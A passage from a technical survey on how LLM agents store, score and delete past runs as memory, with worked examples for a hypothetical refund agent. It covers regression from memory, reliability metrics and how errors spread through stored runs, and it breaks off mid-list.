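The sums cover all later tasks for which the program retrieved $\tau$. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the program retrieved $\tau$ during that task. This number can be more than one because the agent searches the store at every decision. $Q$ is therefore the success rate of the tasks that used the example, weighted by how many times each task retrieved it.

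Suppose the refund agent has used three of its stored runs as follows:

| Stored run | Later requests that used it | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle, cracked | Retrieved 3 times, success; 2 times, success; once, failure | (3 + 2) / 6 = 0.83 |
| Lamp, broken switch | Retrieved 2 times, success; 2 times, failure; once, success | (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.60 |
| Juicer from a partner seller | Retrieved once, success; 2 times, failure; once, failure | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |

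The kettle and lamp runs were each used in three tasks, two of which succeeded. The kettle run scores higher because the agent hardly used it in the task that failed. If a run has been used in fewer than three tasks, Sarukkai and colleagues give it the agent's average success rate instead.

To build the final store, their program collects the successful runs for each training task from all five parallel stores and keeps only the one with the highest $Q$. This raised the success rate on Wordcraft from 64% to 72%. As a check, they also built stores from the runs with the lowest $Q$. These did worse at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but on InterCode-SQL they did worse only while the stores were small. Since every run in both kinds of store had succeeded, $Q$ evidently contains information that the success label lacks.

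### Why Q can mislead

The juicer run in the table above may be worth keeping despite its low $Q$, because the program retrieves it for requests about partner sellers, which are harder. Suppose the agent would have handled only 5% of those requests correctly without the juicer run, and 85% of the ordinary damage claims without the kettle run. Then the juicer run raised success by 20 percentage points, and the kettle run lowered it by two. $Q$ measures how often the agent succeeds when given an example, which depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on what the example contributes.

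Evidence that Sarukkai and colleagues collected for another purpose suggests this worry is realistic. They trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's success from a task's goal and starting situation. On InterCode-SQL, it ranked a task the agent would complete above one it would fail 77% of the time. If a task's wording indicates its difficulty, a program that retrieves examples by wording will use some of them mostly on easy tasks and others mostly on hard ones.

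Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, tested a nearly identical score in a simulation where the true usefulness of every memory was known. When the program retrieved memories at random, the rank correlation between score and true usefulness was 0.89 after 10,000 tasks. When harder tasks called for different memories, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so better memories tended to have lower scores. Calculating the score from hard tasks alone raised the correlation to a weak +0.14. The score also cannot distinguish a useful memory from a useless one that the program always retrieves with it.

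Sarukkai and colleagues limit this distortion by comparing $Q$ only between runs of the same training task, which the program is likely to retrieve for similar later tasks. A rule that deletes every run with a $Q$ below 0.5, whatever its task, would tend to keep examples for easy requests and remove examples for hard ones.

*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measures a memory's contribution by experiment. It reserves a few places in the prompt for memories drawn at random, then estimates a memory's value as the average result with it in the prompt minus the average result without it. The random draw spreads hard and easy tasks evenly between the two averages.

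The random draw also makes it possible to score memories that the search never retrieves, whose usefulness can't be judged from ordinary logs. In LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the search never retrieved 54% of the memories that Behnam and Wang's test questions required. A comparison method that randomly removed memories from the store but left the search unchanged ranked a required memory above an unneeded one 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing memories for the prompt at random raised this to 66%.

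Even then, a single score per memory was a poor guide to what to keep, because a memory's usefulness varied so much between questions that none of the averages they tried predicted its value for new questions well. The stored memories were mostly facts from conversations, each of which may matter for only one question, whereas a refund procedure should apply to many requests. The shop could use the same method in a test environment, where a badly chosen example can't cost a customer money.

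### Rules for deleting runs

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) explains that deletion rules are usually based on a record's age, how often the program retrieves it, or an estimate of its importance. The survey also notes that many systems avoid deleting anything when storage is cheap. Text rarely causes storage problems, but an unwanted example can still take up a place in the prompt.

Xiong and colleagues tested three rules in combination with selective admission. Periodic deletion removes records that the program has hardly used lately. For the health agent, it ran every 200 tasks and deleted any record without a single retrieval in that time. History-based deletion looks at results. Once the program has retrieved a record at least five times, it calculates

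$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the evaluator's grade for the $j$-th task that used the record and $n$ is the number of such tasks. If $\bar{u}$ is no higher than a threshold $\beta$, the program deletes the record. With grades of 0 and 1, $\bar{u}$ is the same as $Q$ for an agent that searches once per task.

Combined deletion applies both rules. The paper's formula would delete a record only if it met both conditions, but the resulting stores were smaller than those under either rule alone, so the program presumably deleted records that met at least one. The table again shows success rates in per cent and store sizes:

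| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict | Periodic | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict | History-based | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Model judge | None | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
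| Model judge | Periodic | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Model judge | History-based | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Model judge | Combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Periodic deletion removed between 60% and 85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than two percentage points, so most of the records were evidently redundant.

History-based deletion depends on the evaluator, which decides which runs to store and grades the later tasks that use them. It raised the scores of all three agents when the grades were correct, two of them by about four points. With the model judge, it lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, because the judge's errors led the program to delete useful records. A team without reliable grades would be safer with periodic deletion or no deletion.

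The thresholds also don't account for how difficult a question is. With the strict evaluator, Xiong and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.7 for the health agent, which answers only about 40% of questions correctly. A record that neither helps nor harms would average around 0.4, so the program would delete it after five uses. Only records for questions the agent usually gets right would remain. Accuracy rose anyway, perhaps because other records could replace the deleted ones. A threshold relative to the agent's usual success on similar requests would make more sense in a shop, where rare types of request may have only one example.

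### Misaligned experience replay

To find out why history-based deletion helped, Xiong and colleagues divided the tasks by whether the program later deleted the retrieved record whose output was most like the agent's. The requests were about equally similar to the retrieved ones in both groups, but the agent's output was much less like the record's output when the record was later deleted. They use the term "misaligned experience replay" for cases where a record looks relevant but the agent's output doesn't follow it.

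The second kettle case, with its partner seller, suggests how this could happen. If an agent notices the seller, it will depart from the original kettle run, so the example helps it little and takes a place that the juicer run could have filled. This explanation for the gains from deletion is still a hypothesis. The records could also have low grades because the program retrieved them for hard tasks, on which an agent is less likely to produce the same output as before.

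### Changing tasks and a limited store

An example can lose its value when the tasks change. To simulate this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the health and driving tasks into three groups of similar requests and presented one group after another. The agents with strict selection generally performed about as well as they had with the tasks in the original order. On the health records, combined deletion did better than history-based deletion alone. This is probably because the program stops retrieving records from the previous group, so history-based deletion never checks them again, while periodic deletion removes them.

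The health agent was also tested with its store limited to 100 records, the number it started with. After each task, the program first applied periodic deletion and then, if the store was still too large, removed the record with the lowest average grade. The agent still performed much better than the one with a fixed store of the same size. On the driving task, raising the limit improved performance by less and less.

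Both tests measured overall success. If the shop gets no partner-seller requests for a few months, periodic deletion will remove the juicer run, and the success rate will stay the same until the next such request arrives.

### Removing lessons and ranking runs

*Remember Me, Refine Me* uses a similar rule for its lessons. The program counts how many times it has retrieved each lesson ($f$) and how many of those times the task succeeded ($u$). It removes the lesson if $f \ge 5$ and $u/f \le 0.5$. After a new failure, a model suggests what went wrong and the agent tries again, up to three times. The program stores the suggestion only if a new attempt succeeds.

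The paper reports what each part adds for Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3. Each task has four attempts:

| Components | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from all new runs | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| Lessons from successes only | 44.3 | 64.7 |
| The same, with retries after failures | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 45.2 | 68.0 |

Choosing what to add brought most of the improvement in average success. Deletion hardly changed that average, but with it the agent solved about five more of the 150 tasks at least once. The fixed limit of 0.5 is again questionable, because the same agent succeeded in only 25% of its attempts on AppWorld, so a lesson with no effect would probably fall below the limit. Updating the store during the test still raised success on AppWorld from 17.1% to 24.7%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of deletion from that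 of new lessons.

A program can use the same information without deleting anything. In the system of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, each stored experience has a running value, which changes after every task that uses it:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the result of the task and $\alpha$ determines how quickly old results lose influence. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success ($r=1$) and falls to 0.4 after a failure ($r=0$). The program makes a shortlist of similar experiences, then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and value. On held-out tasks from four benchmarks, this agent beat an agent using *Memp*'s memory by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and by 5.8 on ALFWorld.

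Ranking stored runs is easier to undo than deleting them, because a low-ranked run is still available if its score turns out to be wrong. But a run's score changes only when the program retrieves that run, so one that failed on a few hard requests early on may stay near the bottom unless the program occasionally tries it again.

### Keeping the only example of its kind

Researchers in case-based reasoning faced the same choice long before language models. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, distinguished a system's performance, or speed, from its competence, the range of problems it can solve. A common policy at the time deleted the cases with the lowest utility, calculated as frequency of use times average time saved, minus time spent searching. This policy is harmless if the system can also solve problems from scratch, but a system that relies entirely on cases may lose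 the ability to solve some problems.

Smyth and Keane define the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can be used to solve. To estimate it, they check which of the other stored problems the case could solve. They then sort the cases into four types:

| Type | Definition | Possible example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem | The juicer run, if it is the only partner sale |
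| Spanning | Links areas that other cases already cover | A run about one damaged and one missing item, next to separate runs for each |
| Support | Belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage | One of forty nearly identical runs about cracked kettles |
| Auxiliary | Another case covers everything it covers, and more | A run about a cheap damaged item, next to one that handles both cheap and expensive items |

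Footprint deletion removes auxiliary cases first, then cases from the largest support group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only if nothing else is left. It was tested on a system that estimates house prices. The system started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store at most 75. After the 160 problems, footprint deletion had preserved the full competence of the original cases, while random deletion had reduced it to 86% and deletion by utility to 80%. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that deleting by utility can be worse than deleting at random if utility depends on how often a case comes up.

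A language model depends less on its stored examples, since it can attempt a request without one. *Forget to Improve* (2026) argues that deleting low-value experience does little harm because the agent's skills remain in the weights. That is true of general skills, such as looking up an order before refunding it, but not of facts that only the example store contains, such as the exact words `"partner sale"` that the policy tool accepts.

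The shop could estimate coverage by replaying each old request in a test environment, once with each of its nearest neighbours in the prompt, once with no examples and once with its original run. A run is pivotal if the agent succeeds with it but fails with no examples and with each neighbour. With 300 stored runs and five neighbours each, this takes 1,500 replays, plus 600 for the other two conditions. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that stored requests resemble future ones, and Smyth and Keane also assume that they do.

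They also describe combining the two policies, using coverage to choose the group of cases to delete from and utility to choose which cases in that group to delete. $Q$ would be well suited to choosing within a group. Forty runs about cracked kettles serve requests of roughly the same difficulty, so a low score among them is more likely to indicate a bad example.

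## Which tasks and models benefit, and which get worse

Storing successful runs has raised agents' average success in several experiments, but the gains vary by task and model. Researchers usually judge rules for adding and deleting runs by this average, which can rise even while an agent starts to fail at requests it used to handle.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 100 old requests, once without memory and once with it:

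| | Succeeds with memory | Fails with memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without memory | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fails without memory | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The average rises from 80% to 84%, but eight customers whose requests the agent used to handle correctly now get a wrong result. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measure the two effects separately. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that succeed with memory, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that fail with memory, here 8 of 80, or 10%. If $p$ is the success rate without memory, $G$ the Gain and $R$ the Regression, the average changes by

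$$\Delta = (1-p)\,G - p\,R$$

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. An agent that solves half its tasks breaks even when Gain equals Regression. An agent that solves 80% needs a Gain four times its Regression to break even, and one that solves 95% needs a Gain nineteen times its Regression. The same small Regression therefore lowers a good agent's success rate more than a poor agent's.

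### Ordinary variation between runs

An agent's output varies from run to run, so some tasks change from success to failure even when the agent has no memory. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ran each test task three times without memory and used the majority result as the reference. They then ran the same agent three more times, still without memory. The new runs failed on 9.7% of the tasks that the reference counted as solved.

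The shop should therefore expect a Regression of roughly 10%, as in the invented table, even if it changes nothing. An agent that solves a request 80% of the time will win a majority of three runs about 90% of the time, so the request will usually count as solved, but the agent will still fail one rerun in five. A study that compares one run with memory to one run without it can't distinguish this variation from harm caused by the memory.

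### Lessons that link to their source runs

Lee and colleagues used this control to test WikiTrace, a memory system that keeps a path from each lesson back to the run it came from. For every past run, it stores three kinds of text:

- the raw run, with every step and the outcome
- a summary of why the run seems to have succeeded or failed
- up to three lessons, each stating what to do, when it applies and whether the source run succeeded

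The agent starts a task with all the lessons in its prompt, along with a list of the three past runs whose tasks are most similar. The prompt includes an instruction to open a lesson's source run if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failure, and whenever an action fails. In the shop, an agent that doubted the €50 photo rule could open the lamp run and read the policy text behind it.

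The test covered eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks: household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, AppWorld, and the retail part of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each memory system learned from the same 38 to 54 training runs per benchmark, with correct outcome labels, and its memory then stayed fixed. These are the scores in per cent, averaged over three trials:

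| Memory | Retail | AppWorld, familiar apps | AppWorld, new apps | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 75.4 | 72.7 | 79.5 |
| AWM | 85.5 | 79.3 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 86.4 | 80.8 | 70.7 | 81.7 |
| ExpeL | 82.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| Lessons without links | 85.1 | 86.8 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace | 88.2 | 89.5 | 75.8 | 90.2 |

WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight sets. Its Regression was 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for the same lessons without links and 9.7% for the reruns, so both kinds of lesson made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already do. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 percentage points above that of the reruns, compared with 27 for unlinked lessons and 7 to 14 for the three older systems.

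More than half of WikiTrace's average improvement came from two sets of crafting tasks. On the retail tasks, which are closest to the refund agent's work, it gained only 1.4 points, which is within the variation between trials. Agents with the other four kinds of memory scored below the agent without memory. On AppWorld, WikiTrace helped more when the apps were familiar, adding 14.1 points with apps from the training tasks and 3.1 with new ones.

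The links may not account for all of WikiTrace's improvement, because the version without them also lacked the instruction about when to check a lesson. In the text games, WikiTrace did better than unlinked lessons even in runs where the agent never opened a source, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. A warning not to trust every lesson might therefore provide part of the benefit with almost no extra work. Opening a source helped most after a problem, such as a failed action or the agent doubting a lesson. In those cases, WikiTrace's lead over unlinked lessons was 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong.

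### Why agents failed tasks they could already do

Lee and colleagues also examined the clearest candidates for harm, in which the agent had solved a task in all three runs without memory but failed it with memory. They found 355 such failures across the five memory systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, compared each failed run with a successful one, looked for the step where they diverged and chose a cause:

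| Cause | All five systems | Lessons without links | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory item was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| A sound item didn't fit the task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a sound item | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent missed a better item | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

The judge traced 184 of the 355 failures, or 52%, to a memory item that the agent had followed. It found no such item for the other 48%, which is plausible because an agent can solve a task three times in a row and fail the fourth time by chance. The judge relied mainly on the agent's written reasoning, so it could miss influences that the agent didn't mention.

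A wrong rule caused one of the failures on ALFWorld. ExpeL had derived the rule that a task to examine an object under a lamp ends when the object is beside the lit lamp. But in one of the runs it derived this rule from, the task ended only when the agent picked the object up. An agent that followed the rule switched on the lamp, declared the task finished and failed.

In one AppWorld task, the agent failed because it used a sound memory item that didn't apply. The user had asked it to do what a friend requested in a text message, which involved an Amazon order and a payment request. The agent followed a ReasoningBank strategy for answering contacts who ask for information and texted the friend a confirmation that nobody had asked for.

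Access to the source runs halved failures from wrong or unsuitable lessons, from 26 to 13. But misuse rose from two cases to six, although these numbers are small.

### Stronger models may lose

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix bugs in large software projects. REM rewrites each past run as a document of about 270 tokens, with sections on locating the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. The agent reads the best-matching document before it starts. The first time a test or other check fails, not counting tests the agent wrote itself, REM also shows the agent the edits from the old run for one step.

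On 99 tasks, repeated three times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% with REM and 24.9% without memory. Among the 297 pairs of runs, 20 were solved only with REM and 12 only without memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Processing costs fell by 17% with REM. Showing the model complete past runs or ordinary summaries did not raise the success rate, even when the benchmark's own labels identified the right run to show.

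Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues then gave the same memory to five Claude models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with one run per condition:

| Model | No memory | Retrieved document | Full REM | Document of the labelled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
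| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |

The document never reduced the success rate of the three models that solved at most 31.3% of tasks unaided. The two models that solved more than 47% unaided lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points, with the largest loss for Sonnet 5 when the old edits stayed in its prompt. The losses remained when the labelled run replaced the retrieved one, so poor retrieval can't fully explain them. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that the document replaces reasoning that would have led a strong model to the fault. Strong models also had less to gain in speed. Sonnet 4.5 needed 72 turns without memory and 66 with the document, while Opus 4.8 needed about 25 either way.

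A high starting success rate doesn't explain the losses by itself. An agent that starts at 47.5% breaks even if its Gain is about nine tenths of its Regression, so Opus 4.8 must have lost solved tasks at a higher rate than it fixed failed ones. But each model had only one run per condition. Sonnet 4.5 solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks in three identical runs without memory, so Sonnet 5's loss of two tasks with the document may be due to chance. Opus 4.8's loss of eight tasks is harder to explain that way.

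Other tests support a weaker version of this pattern, in which stronger agents benefit less. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the WebArena experiments with AWM and ReasoningBank on a stronger agent built on GPT-5-mini. Without memory, the agent succeeded 54.8% of the time. AWM lowered this by 0.7 points, and ReasoningBank raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. In the original experiment, ReasoningBank had raised a weaker agent's success rate by about seven points.

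Studies of skills, the written procedures that developers install for an agent, also include newer models. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills generally helped smaller models more than larger ones within the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Nvidia's Nemotron models were exceptions and hardly benefited. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent program. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reports that carefully prepared skills raised the average score by 16.6 points but lowered scores on 13 of the tasks, and that skills the models wrote themselves were no substitute.

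DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 94.3% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms without memory and 98.8% with WikiTrace, so the 47% line is not a general threshold. A model's success rate probably matters less than whether the past runs contain something it doesn't already know.

### Benchmarks that control what an agent can reuse

Testing this idea requires tasks in which an agent can learn something from earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Bench* that tasks strung together from ordinary benchmarks can't test this, because they are meant to be independent and a better model can solve them without learning from earlier ones. They built six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure that no model could know from training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and scores higher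 if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes outdated.

All 12 systems did better on average than copies of themselves that started every task afresh. Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the prompt gained the most, achieving 25.4% of the improvement still possible over its copy. With the same arrangement, Opus 4.7 achieved 19.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2%. Dedicated memory systems generally did no better than the plain history, and some were far more expensive.

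Strong models can therefore benefit from experience, but mostly on certain tasks. Sonnet 4.6 improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio transmitters, where each task added knowledge that stayed valid. It gained little in poker, disease outbreak studies or software work. In the outbreak studies, the systems seemed to learn misleading correlations. For the refund agent, this suggests storing the exact wording that the policy tool accepts and leaving out general advice on reading a request carefully.

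Notes on failed approaches can also save work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 trying to speed up a graphics program. After several rounds, it had found that one method helped little, but when the researchers erased its memory, it spent effort on that method again. In other cases, memory kept an agent on a mediocre approach when starting fresh would have led to a better one.

The best form of memory may also depend on the task. In *Memory Tax* (2026), an agent built on a small model sometimes did better on web tasks with workflows or strategies than with complete past runs. On tool-use tasks, several methods for writing lessons did worse than retrieving the runs.

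A shop's log also contains many runs unrelated to the current request. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such material affects agents that fix software. The researchers matched 555 tasks with 4,869 earlier ones from the same projects. Engineers checked how useful each earlier task would be, and reviewers removed any that gave away the answer. The researchers also had to block sites where the agent could find the published fixes. On the 344 tasks they used, the agent without memory solved 93.3% with open web access and 73.2% with those sites blocked.

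They tested five memory systems on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed and 50 that it usually solved. In the table, successes gained and lost are percentages of all tasks in the group, so their difference is the change in the average:

| Tasks | Earlier tasks in memory | Gained | Lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Related only | 11.7 | 7.1 | +4.6 |
| Usually failed | Related and unrelated | 11.5 | 8.0 | +3.5 |
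| Usually solved | Related only | 3.4 | 2.5 | +0.9 |
| Usually solved | Related and unrelated | 3.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |

Unrelated history hardly reduced the gains but tended to increase the losses. The effect is small, and the last two rows are uncertain because there were only 50 usually solved tasks. Some of the gains and losses come from ordinary variation.

Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore read the failed runs on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. In 115 of them, memory had visibly contributed to the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after correctly identifying the files to change. Similarly, a refund agent could find the right order but apply the damaged-goods rule to a late delivery.

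### Average success and reliability

A shop also needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, which average success doesn't measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attempts are independent, then over $N$ tasks

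$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both pass@1 and pass^4. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time also scores 80% on pass@1, but only 41% on pass^4.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the measure comes from τ-bench, where GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but solved only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Newer models' results still vary a great deal between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that scores changed between runs on 18% of them for a GPT Sol model and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. On a set of 87 tasks, the Sonnet model solved 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 every time.

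Fewer measurements exist of how memory affects reliability, but the available results with a fixed store are encouraging. Reflections in AWS's retail test and well-chosen runs in Gupta and colleagues' AppWorld experiment both made repeated success more common. WikiTrace's low Regression also suggests more consistent results on tasks the agent can usually solve.

If an agent builds its store while it works, chance also affects what it learns. Ye and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for each combination of memory system and group of tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the success rate varied more between repetitions with memory than without it. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst repetition was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of variability, but Sarukkai and colleagues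 also found that identical procedures produced stores of different quality. A team using such an agent builds its store only once, so it can't tell from its success rate whether it was lucky.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures changes in reliability by counting how many tasks enter or leave the group that an agent solves every time. The shop could use this count to find types of request that stopped being safe to automate after it added memory.

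### Simulated shops and real customers

Text games suit memory because their rules stay fixed and a fact the agent discovers in one run remains true in the next. The retail tasks in τ-bench are closer to deployed work. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they involve returns, exchanges and account changes, and the agent has to follow explicit policies over several turns. But a language model plays the customer, so the agent can't lose a real customer's trust or money.

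Benchmarks can also present tasks in an unrealistically helpful order. Ye and colleagues noticed that WebArena's usual order starts with easier tasks, which lets the agent collect good examples early. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. A shop's tools may also change without notice. In tests in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time after such a change, compared with 63% for agents with no experience.

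Companies have published some results from live systems, but these don't isolate the effect of memory. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which did not test memory, reports on customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. Across four deployed versions, scores in simulated conversations correlated strongly with scores in production. This supports using simulation to compare versions of an agent, although four versions is a small sample.

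*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) compared two complete systems on about two million visitors to the shopping service Taobao Live. The new system increased views of product pages, but the two systems differed in several ways, and page views don't measure whether answers were correct. *CogniLife* (2026) proposes a live test that is closer to the missing experiment, in which users can start from a template based on a similar past case. The main measure is the share of users who go on to complete a successful run. The researchers had not yet carried out the test.

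## How an agent's errors return through its memory

Xiong and colleagues measured error propagation in their driving agent. How far a mistake spreads depends mainly on how closely the agent follows its examples and how many wrong runs pass the admission filter.

### A small model of the loop

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose every stored run is either good or bad, and the program picks one at random as the example for each new request. The agent fails 20% of the time after a good example and 70% of the time after a bad one. Let $b$ now stand for the share of bad runs in the store and $e$ for the agent's error rate. Then

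$$e = 0.2\,(1-b) + 0.7\,b = 0.2 + 0.5\,b$$

If the program stores everything, each new run is bad with probability $e$. The store gets worse while $e$ is above $b$ and better while it is below, so it settles where the two are equal:

$$b = 0.2 + 0.5\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4$$

The error rate is then 40% as well, twice the rate with only good examples. A bad example raises the chance of failure by 50 percentage points, so 20 bad runs in a hundred lead to 10 more, those lead to 5 more, and so on, for a total of 40.

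Now add a filter that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. The share of bad runs among those it admits is

$$\frac{0.3\,e}{0.3\,e + 0.9\,(1-e)} = \frac{e}{3-2e}$$

Setting this equal to $b$ and replacing $e$ with $0.2 + 0.5b$ gives

$$b^2 - 2.1\,b + 0.2 = 0$$

with the solutions 0.1 and 2. A share can't be larger than 1, so $b$ settles at 0.10 and the error rate at 25%. To check, take 100 runs at that error rate: 67.5 of the 75 successes and 7.5 of the 25 failures enter the store, and 7.5 is a tenth of 75. The same filter let in 7.7% wrong runs in the earlier calculation, which ignored feedback, so the loop adds only a little when the filter is this good.

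Other filters lead to other end points:

| Filter | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Bad runs in the store | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| The filter above | 90% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Two model reviewers | 82% | 12% | 4% | 22% |
| A judge that misses the agent's mistake | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| No failures accepted | 90% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two different models review lessons about customer-service tasks and kept a lesson only if both approved. One model alone accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%, but together they accepted 12%, about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. These percentages fit a pool of only 25 wrong lessons, in which case the 12% is three lessons.

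The fourth row matters most for the refund agent. If the judge makes the same mistake as the agent, such as overlooking the photo rule, the shop's filter does not stop that mistake.

The damage also builds up slowly. If the program starts with 100 good runs and stores every new one, the expected share of bad runs in a store of $n$ runs is about $0.4\,(1-\sqrt{100/n})$. The error rate is therefore about 30% at 400 runs and 35% at 1,600. A trial of a few hundred requests would show only part of the eventual increase in errors.

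### Where the model is too simple

Real programs retrieve examples by similarity, so one bad run about partner sellers can affect most partner sales and no ordinary damage claims, while barely changing the overall error rate. Agents also often see several examples at once, and their errors may not rise linearly with the number of bad examples.

The store needn't grow either. If each new run replaced the one the agent had copied, a good entry would turn bad with probability 0.2 and a bad one good with probability 0.3. The bad share would still settle at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. *RoMeRL* (2026) derives an upper bound of this form for a memory with a fixed number of entries. It also shows that a wrong entry lasts at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average, where $\lambda$ is the minimum chance that an update corrects it. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, that limit is just over three updates.

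In one experiment, the loop behaved quite differently from the straight-line model. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models the same question about an invented company 150 times. The prompt contained eight records drawn at random from a store, and each answer became a new record. The store began with ten records, nine of which had one digit wrong. Of 220 repetitions of the experiment, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones and only 8 in between. Chen and colleagues attribute this split to how copying increased with the number of false records in the prompt.

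An average such as 40% may therefore describe few individual memory stores. Two shops using the same software could end up with very different stores, one with few errors and the other with many. But these records each held a single number, and a refund run gives the agent more to check against, such as the text of the policy.

Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that favoured answers consistent with the majority. With it, all five models ended up with about 99% false records, because the filter rejected the corrections. Verified answers helped more when they came early. In a small test, 20% of the memory stores ended up mostly false when the verified answers came first, 40% when the same number came last, and 47% when there were none. This is a reason for the shop to have people check the first runs most carefully.

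### How a deleted mistake comes back

In the model, a bad run causes harm by appearing in a later prompt. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes another route, "error reproduction," in which the mistake returns in a newly written lesson.

An old run in which the refund agent paid for a €64 lamp without requesting a photo can cause error propagation. The program retrieves it, and the agent pays for a €70 toaster in the same way. Reproduction takes more steps:

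1. A model reads the kettle run and writes the lesson "Refund damaged items without asking for a photo." This was right for a €38 kettle but is wrong above €50.
2. A customer reports a broken €72 blender. The agent follows the lesson and pays at once. The judge misses the photo rule, so the run enters the store as a success.
3. A reviewer notices the lesson and deletes it.
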